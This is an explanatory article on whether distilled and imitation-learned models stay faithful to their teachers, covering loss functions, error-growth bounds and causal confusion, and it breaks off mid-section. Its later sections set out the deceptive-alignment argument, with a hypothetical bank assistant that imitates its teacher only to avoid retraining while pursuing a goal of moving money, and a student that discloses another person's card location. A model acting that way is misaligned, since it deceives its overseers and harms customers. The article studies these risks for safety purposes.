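# Do copied AI models behave like their teachers? The faithfulness of imitation learning and distillation

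## What it means for a copied model to be faithful

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model to act like a demonstrator, which can be a person or another machine. For example, a household robot might learn to fold towels from someone who shows it the folds, watches it try and corrects its mistakes. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) treat both demonstrator and imitator as policies, meaning rules for picking an action given everything that has happened so far. They write that events with the imitator running should probably unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time.

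Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers record pairs of situations and actions, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. For example, a model can learn to steer a car from camera footage matched with how far a human driver turned the wheel at each moment. It learns only from the recordings, and no one corrects it during training when it drifts towards the kerb.

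Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained a small translation network on the output of a large one. The student ran ten times faster with little loss of quality, and it could run on an ordinary smartphone. Distillation of this sort is imitation learning with a model as the demonstrator. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, called the context, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

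The recordings and outputs used to train a copy cover only some of the situations it will meet. The rest are off-distribution, meaning unlike those in the training data. Whether the copy still behaves like its original in those situations depends on how engineers made it and on how we define similar behavior.

### Why people copy models

Cost is the oldest reason to copy a model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), because the best systems were too cumbersome to serve to large numbers of users. In speech recognition, they distilled the averaged predictions of ten networks into a single network, which kept more than 80 per cent of the accuracy gained by averaging. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories routinely distil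 their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

Distillation can also reduce the computing time needed for training. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites figures from the makers of the Qwen models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, took 17,920 processor hours to bring a small model to 67.6 per cent on a mathematics competition test. Distillation from a stronger teacher reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours.

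Another motive for copying a model is to pass on behaviour that was expensive to train. Developers spend heavily on teaching a base model (the model from which further training starts) to follow instructions, converse and decline certain requests. They want smaller or specialised models to have these abilities without repeating the work. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) includes well-calibrated uncertainty and robustness among the properties a student should take over, so that the cheaper model is safe to deploy. Outsiders also copy models. According to Anthropic, the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Claude to improve their own models.

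Some researchers also hope to reach safe AI by imitating humans. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) considers imitation unlikely to keep up with other training methods in the long run, but suggests it may be good enough to produce research assistants that help with the rest of the alignment problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it learned from, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that such systems imitate nearly everyone who ever wrote anything, and can add tools and fast search. These plans depend on faithfulness far more than a phone app does, because their whole case for safety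 is that the system does what a decent person would do, and that case fails if the system does something else. When a translation app occasionally departs from its teacher, the user gets an odd sentence.

### Three ways to distil a language model

The simplest way to copy a model is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Kim and Rush ran their teacher over a set of source sentences, kept the best translation that a search procedure found for each, and trained the student on the result as if it were ordinary data. This method requires only the teacher's answers, so outsiders can copy a model they have no other access to. However, those answers may cover only a small part of the teacher's distribution. In the German–English experiments, the single translation that a minimal search returned held on average 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability. Thinking Machines points out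 that if engineers instead sample enough answers at random from the teacher, the text gives an unbiased estimate of its distribution.

Matching the teacher's full probabilities for the next token gives the student much more information per example. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of an image network that recognises a BMW. It assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratios between these probabilities carry information about how the network generalises that the label "BMW" leaves out. Such probabilities can be as small as one in a million, so they barely affect training. To increase their effect, the researchers raised a setting called temperature, which flattens the distribution. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its simple form, a vocabulary that both models share.

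Both of these methods usually train the student on text it didn't write. In use, the student continues from its own words, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts the teacher would never have reached, where errors may accumulate over a long task. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines compares learning from teacher-written text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade the novice's own moves.

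In one example from the same post, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The large teacher grading its response penalizes the phrases that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) treat this as a general hazard, since a capable teacher can mislead once the student's text has gone wrong.

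### What each loss punishes

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Write $c$ for the context, $q(a\mid c)$ for the teacher's probability that the next token is $a$, and $p(a\mid c)$ for the student's. When the student trains on text, the loss for each token $y$ in the text is $-\log p(y\mid c)$, which is large when the student gave that token little chance. When the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities, each possible token counts in proportion to the teacher's probability for it, and the result is the cross-entropy:

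$$H(q,p) = -\sum_a q(a\mid c)\,\log p(a\mid c) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The term $H(q)$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out its own probabilities are, and nothing the student does can change it. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore means lowering the remaining term, the forward KL divergence. A KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are identical. It is not symmetric, so a reverse version exists as well:

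$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a\mid c)\log\frac{q(a\mid c)}{p(a\mid c)} \qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c)\log\frac{p(a\mid c)}{q(a\mid c)}$$

Forward KL penalizes the student for giving little probability to something the teacher might well write, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing what the teacher would hardly ever write. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) describes how a student too small to match its teacher exactly spreads out to cover all the teacher's likely answers under forward KL, but settles on one of them under reverse KL.

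A made-up example shows how the choice between forward and reverse KL affects whether a student that has lost its teacher's caution counts as the better copy. Suppose a teacher opens its reply to a borderline request with "Sure" 49.5% of the time, "Sorry" 49.5% of the time, and "Banana" 1% of the time. A lopsided student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each, while a vague student gives each word a third. Using natural logarithms, the forward KL is 1.59 for the lopsided student and 0.36 for the vague one, so the vague student counts as the better copy even though it opens with "Banana" a third of the time. The reverse KL is 0.63 for the lopsided student and 0.91 for the vague one, so it favors the lopsided student, which almost never refuses.

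Neither forward nor reverse KL is best in every case. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared several divergences and found that the best choice depended on the task, with reverse KL tending to give better but less varied text. In a pretraining test, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a cross-entropy on data of 2.42 after forward KL and 2.70 after reverse KL (lower is better), although this measure is closely related to the forward KL loss. The difference between the two may also shrink. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that when a student cannot closely match its teacher, reverse KL can make it spread its probability more widely than the teacher does, rather than less, but the paper's own experiments with large language models showed no such effect on average.

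For faithfulness, where the contexts come from matters at least as much as the divergence $D$. In all three ways of distilling, training minimises an average

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mu}\big[\,D\big(q(\cdot\mid c),\,p(\cdot\mid c)\big)\,\big]$$

where $\mu$ stands for whatever process supplies the contexts: a fixed set of documents, the teacher's answers, or the student's own. A context that $\mu$ never produces adds nothing to $L$. The student can do anything at all there and its loss stays the same.

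### Three levels of faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, which is a different matter from how well the student does the task. Stanton and colleagues make the difference plain with students that beat their teachers, since a student can only do so by failing to copy. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance. But fidelity always means fidelity somewhere, and "the copy is faithful" can be a claim about any of the following:

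- **Agreement on the training data:** the student gives the teacher's outputs in the contexts it trained on.
- **Agreement off-distribution:** the student gives the teacher's outputs in situations unlike those in the training data.
- **Agreement in disposition:** the same goals or dispositions lie behind the outputs of both models. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as caution, honesty or a bias.

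Suppose a bank uses a large model as its customer assistant. The model answers questions about accounts and cards, but it refuses to tell a caller where another person's card was last used. Callers rarely ask for this. The bank distils the model into a cheaper one on 100,000 logged conversations, and by chance none of them contains that request. After training, the student's probabilities equal the teacher's on every token in the logs, so the KL divergence there is zero in both directions.

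Then a man asks where his former wife's card was last used. The teacher refuses. The student, which has only seen questions about cards get helpful answers, tells him. It agreed with its teacher on all the training data but fails off-distribution, and it has no disposition to protect other customers. Another student with the same perfect score might have refused. Training could not favour either student, because they differ only on inputs that $\mu$ never produces. Another 100,000 conversations from the same source would not help if they also lacked this kind of request, but a few hundred that included it probably would.

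On-policy distillation does not by itself close this gap. The student writes its own answers, but engineers supply the prompts, and if no prompt asks about another person's card, the teacher never scores a reply to that request. Even with the right prompt, the correction can be weak. Song and Zheng note that when the teacher scores only the token the student wrote, a token that the teacher rates higher but the student almost never produces gets little direct support. Training then discourages "Sure" without directly encouraging "Sorry". Having the teacher score the whole vocabulary avoids this problem.

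A teacher's full probabilities sometimes carry information about cases missing from the student's training data. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits and removed every 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6 per cent of them after the researchers raised its built-in tendency to answer "3". It had presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Similarly, small probabilities of refusal in the teacher's answers to related questions might teach the bank's student some caution. But the researchers chose the size of their correction using test results that included threes, and a bank that does not know which request is missing cannot test for it in the same way.

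Suppose the bank finds the gap and adds a few hundred examples, and the student now refuses even when testers reword the question. Its disposition may still differ from the teacher's. The teacher might decline whatever would help one person track another, while the student may have learned to decline only when a question mentions someone else's card. The student would then still give out a delivery address. Agreement off-distribution would settle every practical question if testers could try every possible input. Because they can't, people use the disposition to predict behavior in the cases they haven't tried. A student can also resemble its teacher unexpectedly through subliminal learning, in which it acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

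### When the goal differs from the training objective

The vocabulary for goals inside a trained model comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This would include a network that plans several moves ahead, but generally not one that only labels pictures. Whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

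Inner alignment is agreement between the goal such a model pursues and the objective it was trained on. Their example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to pursue doors or to pursue red things, and only a test in a maze with blue doors would show which. Outer alignment is the separate question of whether the training objective was the right one, although an entry on the forum LessWrong warns that experienced researchers often cannot tell the two kinds of failure apart. A copied model is trained to match its teacher, whereas the teacher's own goal may be to help customers. A student that adopted the goal of helping customers would be faithful in disposition without having the goal of matching its teacher.

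A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it holds. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that training rewards for reaching corner A of a grid, while its own goal is to reach corner B. The robot runs five times, and training can change it after each of the first two runs but not after later ones. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A deceptively aligned student could match its teacher throughout training, and on any test it treated as training, and behave differently only afterwards.

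## Proofs about how copying errors grow

Training measures a copy's errors only in the contexts used for training, but once the copy is in use, its own actions affect which contexts it meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's errors can compound for this reason, and proved a bound on the lost performance that grows with the square of the task's length. Researchers have since found conditions under which errors grow much more slowly, and others under which they grow exponentially.

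### The quadratic bound

Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and write $J$ for a policy's expected total cost. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the student picks a different action from the teacher at step $t$, in the states the teacher visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these chances over all steps. Until its first error the student has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so the chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that error the student may be somewhere the recordings never covered. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 on that step and on every step that remains:

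$$J(\text{student})-J(\text{teacher})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first error, and the other from the number of steps that an error can spoil.

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$. The chance of at least one error in a run is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. The bound is 1,000, the total for a student that fails at every step, so it guarantees nothing. If errors are independent and the student never recovers from one, it spends about 368 of the 1,000 steps in error on average. In a 100-step task it would spend about 5, so making the task ten times longer multiplies the steps in error by about 75. Better training that cut the error rate to 0.0001 would bring the 368 down to 48, but to keep the number of steps in error constant as tasks get longer,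 the error rate has to fall as fast as $T^2$ rises.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks errors do grow as fast as the bound allows. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct item before it. In use, the model reads its own output instead, as a language model does, so one wrong item can make the later ones wrong until another error cancels it. With the numbers above, the formula for this example gives about 284 wrong items in 1,000.

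### Asking the teacher about the student's states

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the teacher's advice in the states that the student reaches. It works in rounds:

1. The teacher performs the task, and engineers train a first student on the recording.
2. The student performs the task. In early rounds the teacher may take the controls part of the time, so that a poor student doesn't spend the whole session in states that will soon be irrelevant.
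3. For every state in that run, the teacher gives the action it would have taken there.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the data from earlier rounds and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. After many repeats of steps 2 to 4, they keep the student that does best on a validation test.

Training now lowers the error rate on the student's own states, which we can call $\varepsilon_s$. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. To see what this buys, imagine a run in which the teacher acts throughout, then one in which the student takes the first step and the teacher the rest, then one in which the student takes the first two, and so on until the student acts alone. Handing over one more step adds at most $u$, and only if the student errs at that step. After $T$ handovers,

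$$J(\text{student})-J(\text{teacher})\le u\,T\,\varepsilon_s$$

With $u=5$ and the numbers used before, the extra cost is at most 5, where the quadratic bound allowed 1,000.

The growth is linear only if $u$ stays small as the task gets longer, which happens when the teacher could recover from a student's mistake within a few steps, as a driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back. If one mistake ruins everything after it, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. For example, a bank's assistant that has told a man where his former wife's card was last used can't take the answer back. The guarantee also needs a student that can match the teacher across all the states collected, because otherwise $\varepsilon_s$ stays high however many rounds the engineers run.

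Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart. A human drove laps of a track floating in space, and the researchers measured how often each trained driver fell off. More laps from the human did not improve the cloned driver. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because its teacher always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

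On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. A theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda about an imitator that asks for help also relies on the same access to the demonstrator.

### When cloning avoids the growth

DAgger needs a teacher on call, which is often expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked whether cloning from recordings is really so much worse. They studied cloning with the log loss, $-\log p(y\mid c)$, which is the standard loss for language models, and they compared student and teacher over whole runs instead of counting errors step by step. Suppose that training chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, that the teacher's own policy is one of them, and that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$. If the teacher is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state,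 then after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{shortfall in expected reward}\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend directly on the number of steps, $T$. If a run earns one mark at the end, $R$ is 1 and the length of the task makes no difference. If every step can earn a mark, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. For example, with a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and a single mark, the shortfall is at most 0.014 with 95 per cent confidence, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

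This is consistent with the quadratic bound. Student and teacher follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at least once is the same whether we follow the student's path or the teacher's. The theorem shows that this chance, measured over a whole run, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, must then be about $T$ times smaller than this chance, so $T^2\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $T$. In effect, a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the teacher, so the student's error rate per step falls as $T$ grows.

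The argument depends on the student using one rule for all steps, as a transformer does when it applies the same weights at every token. If the student has a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can then do better than cloning. The assumption that the candidates include the teacher is less likely to hold in distillation, where the student is usually smaller than its teacher. That assumption probably failed for the kart drivers too, since they were simple linear models, and a modern network might have learned more from the extra laps.

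Teachers that act partly at random, as language models do when they sample their words, are also harder to copy. Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall may then shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. When every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $T^2$, even if the student can consult the teacher. In their experiments, however, a cloned walker in a physics simulator and a cloned Atari player did no worse, relative to the teacher, on longer tasks. Results were mostly similar in a simplified language-generation test.

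Even where it applies, the theorem concerns average reward over the kinds of situation the demonstrations came from. A student can lose little reward on average and still fail completely on a rare request. If users ask about someone else's card in one conversation in 1,000, a student that always gives the answer loses only 0.001 of the available reward, far less than the 0.014 in the example.

### Why continuous actions are harder

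Those results suit actions that a student can match exactly, such as a word or a chess move. With a steering angle, the student will almost never produce exactly the teacher's number, so it is slightly wrong at nearly every step. The important question is then whether these small errors grow.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that copying errors can grow exponentially even in systems where the effect of any small push dies away quickly, both when nobody steers and when the teacher does. The teacher is deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes of state change its action only a little. The student has the same properties, learns only from recordings and doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. For a family of such tasks, the student's error when it acts on its own is larger than the best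 achievable error on the teacher's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, $T$. An error of 0.001 that grows by 10 per cent a step, for example, passes 1 after 73 steps.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own teacher. Each teacher keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and there are too few recordings to determine which system the student is in. A student that did nothing would be safe in both but would copy the teacher poorly. Any student that imitates well destabilises one of the two systems, and its small errors then multiply.

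The proof no longer applies if the student or the data is changed in one of several ways. The student can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, or it can use a diffusion model, whose randomness varies with the state. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Plain cloning also works if the teacher's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

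The theorem describes what can happen in constructed tasks. Foster and colleagues' cloned walker also chose continuous actions, but it did not get worse over longer runs. The theorem is more of a concern for robots than for language models, because language models choose discrete tokens.

### Causal confusion

A student can also predict the teacher's action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the light and the braking occur together in the recordings. When the network drives, nothing prompts it to start braking, because the light stays off until it brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked drives well, even though it has less information.

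Ordinary validation does not catch this, because the light predicts braking just as well in held-out recordings. The paper reproduces results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the teacher's actions better than one without it, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But when the networks drove, the one given the path averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the other. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Pong after they printed the previous action on the screen. In their tests, a student shown the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did.

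The results may be mixed partly because the recordings contain a few informative moments, when the driver starts to brake and the light is still off. A large enough collection might include enough of these moments to reveal the cause, but an intervention finds it more directly. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then either ask the teacher about states where different subsets lead to different actions, or let the network act on different subsets and compare the rewards. Asking the teacher took far fewer questions than DAgger.

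*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the problem as hidden confounding, in which the road hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the brake light. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze to steer training away from false causes such as the light. A copied assistant could make a similar mistake. If its teacher always stood by an earlier refusal, the student might learn to refuse only when the conversation already contains a refusal.

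### A model's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses how a student can predict its teacher perfectly and still make mistakes when it acts for itself. In the simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the teacher opened and what was inside, but not what the teacher knew. A student trained on them correctly learns that the teacher opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When the student acts for itself, it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is a half.

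The model has treated its own guess as if an informed teacher had made it. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating on a run are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the model chose the action without knowing $\theta$. The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is evidence when the teacher acts, because the teacher's choice reflects what it knows. It is false evidence when the model acts.

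Another of their examples shows how the mistake can persist even when the copy keeps losing. A teacher plays a slot machine with five arms and usually knows which is best. It pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best arm pays out three times in four, and the others one time in four. If the copy happens to pull arm 3, it treats its own pull as evidence and multiplies the odds that arm 3, rather than arm 1, is the best by six. A loss should cut those odds to a third, but together the pull and the loss double them. In one simulated run the copy pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. Two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. In all three runs where the researchers removed the false factor of six, the copy explored and ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

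A language model's actions are the words it has already written. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps returning to the claim after the customer corrects it. They argue that a larger model or more data would not remove this bias. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and observations would not remove it, because a teacher who knew the hidden fact produced all of them. The bias disappears if the observations reveal the fact anyway, or if the student acts during training and a teacher who knows the fact shows what it would have done instead. The second method collects data in the same way as DAgger but corrects a different fault.

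This suggests that distillation adds no new bias of this kind when teacher and student are given exactly the same text, though the student may inherit any bias the teacher has. Distillation could add this bias if the teacher generated its answers using instructions or documents that engineers left out of the student's training data.

### When the teacher sees more than the student

Sometimes the student can't copy the teacher even if it draws all the right conclusions from what it sees. Roboticists often train a teacher in simulation with exact information about its surroundings, then distil it into a student that has only a camera. The resulting loss in performance is called the imitation gap.

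*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) isolates the problem in a small grid world. The teacher sees all eight cells around it and can walk straight to the goal past randomly placed obstacles. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so it must turn to look before moving sideways. The teacher has no reason to turn, so it never demonstrates turning. The teacher succeeded in every run, while its cloned student succeeded in 19 per cent. In a 3D room where the agent collects boxes, the success rates were 100 and 47 per cent.

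Asking this teacher for more advice wouldn't close the gap, because it would still recommend moves based on obstacles the student can't see and still not suggest looking. An earlier method, SITT, penalises the teacher during its own training for acting in ways the student can't match. In the grid world, it raised the student to 72 per cent but lowered the teacher to 91 per cent. Mammadov and colleagues instead make the teacher act on a summary of its observations that keeps only what the student could observe. They stop the teacher's rewards from influencing that summary, so private information can't leak into it. The teacher then learns to turn and look, and the student can copy it. The teacher and student both reached 100 per cent in the grid world, and 99 and 98 per cent respectively in the room.

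The researchers chose these two simulations to expose the gap, so results elsewhere may be less clear. Their remedy also changes the teacher, so engineers can use it when they train both models but not when they copy a finished one.

### Which failures more data removes

More recordings help only if they would eventually favour a faithful student over an unfaithful one.

| Failure | Effect of more recordings of the same kind | What else can help |
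|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors, discrete actions | Removes it if the student can represent the teacher and uses one rule for all steps | The teacher's answers in states the student reaches, if mistakes are recoverable |
| Compounding errors, continuous actions | Lowers the initial error, but exponential growth can remain | More widely spread demonstrations, action chunking or diffusion policies; interaction if the system is unstable |
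| Causal confusion | Sometimes removes it, at a high cost in data | Questions or trials that separate causes from side effects |
| Own actions taken as evidence | None, if the fact stays hidden | The hidden fact itself, or corrections from a teacher who knows it |
| Imitation gap | None, if the student still can't see what the teacher relies on | More information for the student, or a teacher trained on what both can see |

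Someone who copies a language model through its public interface can have the teacher continue the student's own text, which gives some of the access that DAgger needs. But they can't retrain the teacher, and they may not be able to see the instructions it was following. Like on-policy distillation, DAgger also can't cover a request that none of its tasks leads to.

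## The argument that a skilled imitator could still have the wrong goal

Most of the failures described so far occur because the student lacks something, such as data, information or access to the teacher, and they shrink when engineers supply it. Some researchers worry about a student that copies its teacher very well but has a different goal. They accept that better engineering and more capable students reduce many copying errors, but argue that a wrong goal could survive both because the training loss depends only on the student's outputs, not on the reasons for them.

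The argument runs as follows:

1. Many different internal programs would produce the same outputs on a given set of demonstrations.
2. Some of these programs are learned optimisers, which search for actions that serve a goal.
3. A learned optimiser whose goal differs from the teacher's may imitate the teacher in training because imitation serves that goal. Its training loss is then the same as a true copy's.
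4. Greater skill makes a student better at true copying, and equally better at imitating for some other purpose. A low loss therefore can't show which kind of student the engineers have.

Step 3 is the unusual one. Without it, a wrong goal would match the teacher's behaviour only by coincidence, and more data would expose it. If the bank's student had learned to please callers, adding the missing requests about other people's cards to its training data would reveal this and let training correct it. Suppose instead that the student's goal is to move money into a particular account, and that it can work out that engineers will retrain it if it departs from the teacher. It will then refuse those requests as the teacher does, and match the teacher on any other example the engineers add.

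Probability theory shows what the demonstrations can and can't settle. Let $A$ be a program that truly copies the teacher and $B$ one that imitates for another purpose. Then

$$\frac{P(B\mid \text{data})}{P(A\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid B)}{P(\text{data}\mid A)}$$

If both programs give the demonstrations the same probability, the last fraction is 1 however many demonstrations there are, so the odds don't change. For a neural network, the starting odds represent the training method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to find some kinds of program rather than others. Suppose this bias favours simple programs, so that each extra bit in a program's description halves its starting probability. If $B$ takes 20 more bits to describe than $A$, the odds are about a million to one against $B$, and if it takes 20 fewer, they are about a million to one in its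 favour. Training a network is not exactly this calculation, but the formula shows why the dispute is mostly about inductive bias.

### How little a rare departure costs

A student with a different goal might not match its teacher perfectly. Even so, the loss may hardly register the difference. Suppose that at every step the student gives probability $d$ to an action the teacher never takes, and otherwise copies the teacher exactly. The forward KL divergence is then

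$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log(1-d)\approx d$$

If $d$ is one in a million, the penalty is about 0.000001 per action. A real student differs from its teacher in many harmless ways and might have a total divergence of 0.1, of which this departure would be one part in 100,000. When the student trains on sampled text, the loss also varies from token to token. If its standard deviation is 2, engineers would need to average over about four trillion tokens to reduce the sampling error to 0.000001. Yet a widely used system that takes a billion actions would depart from its teacher about 1,000 times.

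More training reduces $d$, but more and more slowly. Under forward KL with the teacher's full probabilities, training lowers the unwanted action's score at a rate proportional to $d$. If nothing else changed that score, each halving of $d$ would take about twice as long as the one before.

A thousand unrelated departures from the teacher's behaviour would probably do little harm. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, a plan that needs three particular departures in a row would come up by chance once in $10^{18}$ attempts. But the departures could be connected. A student might depart with probability one in a million at each step and then pursue a different goal for the rest of the run. If it trains on the teacher's text, this adds only about 0.000001 per action to its loss, because that text never includes the contexts that follow a departure. On-policy distillation handles this better,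 because ten million tokens of the student's own writing would contain about ten such departures, and the teacher could penalise each one and what came next.

A student can also differ from its teacher only in particular situations. Suppose that one training context in a billion contains a certain cue, and that the student then gives the teacher's action a probability of one in a million. The average penalty is $10^{-9}\times\log(10^{6})$, or about 0.000000014. That is about 70 times smaller than the penalty for the student that errs at random, even though this student reliably does the wrong thing when the cue appears. If the cue never appears in training, the penalty is zero.

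So the loss leaves plenty of room for a wrong goal. Whether training would ever put one there is a separate matter.

### Why training might produce an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when a learned optimiser would be useful. Suppose a task comes in $N$ versions, each of which needs its own policy. The training process has a budget of $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend the whole budget on tuning habits for each version. Alternatively, it can spend part of the budget, $f(x)$, on building a search procedure into the model, which then adds $x$ bits to whichever version the model meets. The total for each version is

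$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the budget is 1,000 bits, each bit of search uses 20 bits of it, and the model can manage at most 20 bits of search. With 10 versions of the task, habits alone give each version 100 bits, while maximum search, with the remaining 600 bits put into habits, gives each 80. With 1,000 versions, habits alone give each version 1 bit, and the same mix gives 20.6. Search therefore works better when a task is varied, and few tasks are as varied as imitating everything that people write.

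A bias towards simplicity could have the same effect. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to describe than every turn on the route through a long maze, so favouring short programs can produce a maze-solver even when training uses only one maze. Imitating people may strengthen this effect. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require something like human judgement inside the model, including motives, and that a model able to reason about people's planning could use the same machinery to plan for itself.

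The paper also describes reasons why training might not produce a learned optimiser. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in small steps that each lower the loss, so it may never reach a search procedure that helps only once most of it is in place. Limits on running time also favour ready-made rules over search. The paper describes its own model as a toy with questionable assumptions, and in 2019 it judged that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimisers.

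We can't tell from this which goal a learned optimiser would have. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training selects models by their output, so it doesn't directly control their goals. The most worrying case they describe is deceptive alignment, as with the robot that goes to corner A only until training can no longer change it.

### Whether a deceptive goal could survive training

Cohen and Hutter object that this argument was made about agents trained by reinforcement learning, not imitators. The agents in its examples of deceptive alignment earn rewards for the results of their actions, whereas an imitator is corrected towards a given action in each context. The objection is fair, but it only limits what those examples can prove, so Cohen and Hutter construct a version of the argument for imitators and give two reasons to doubt that too.

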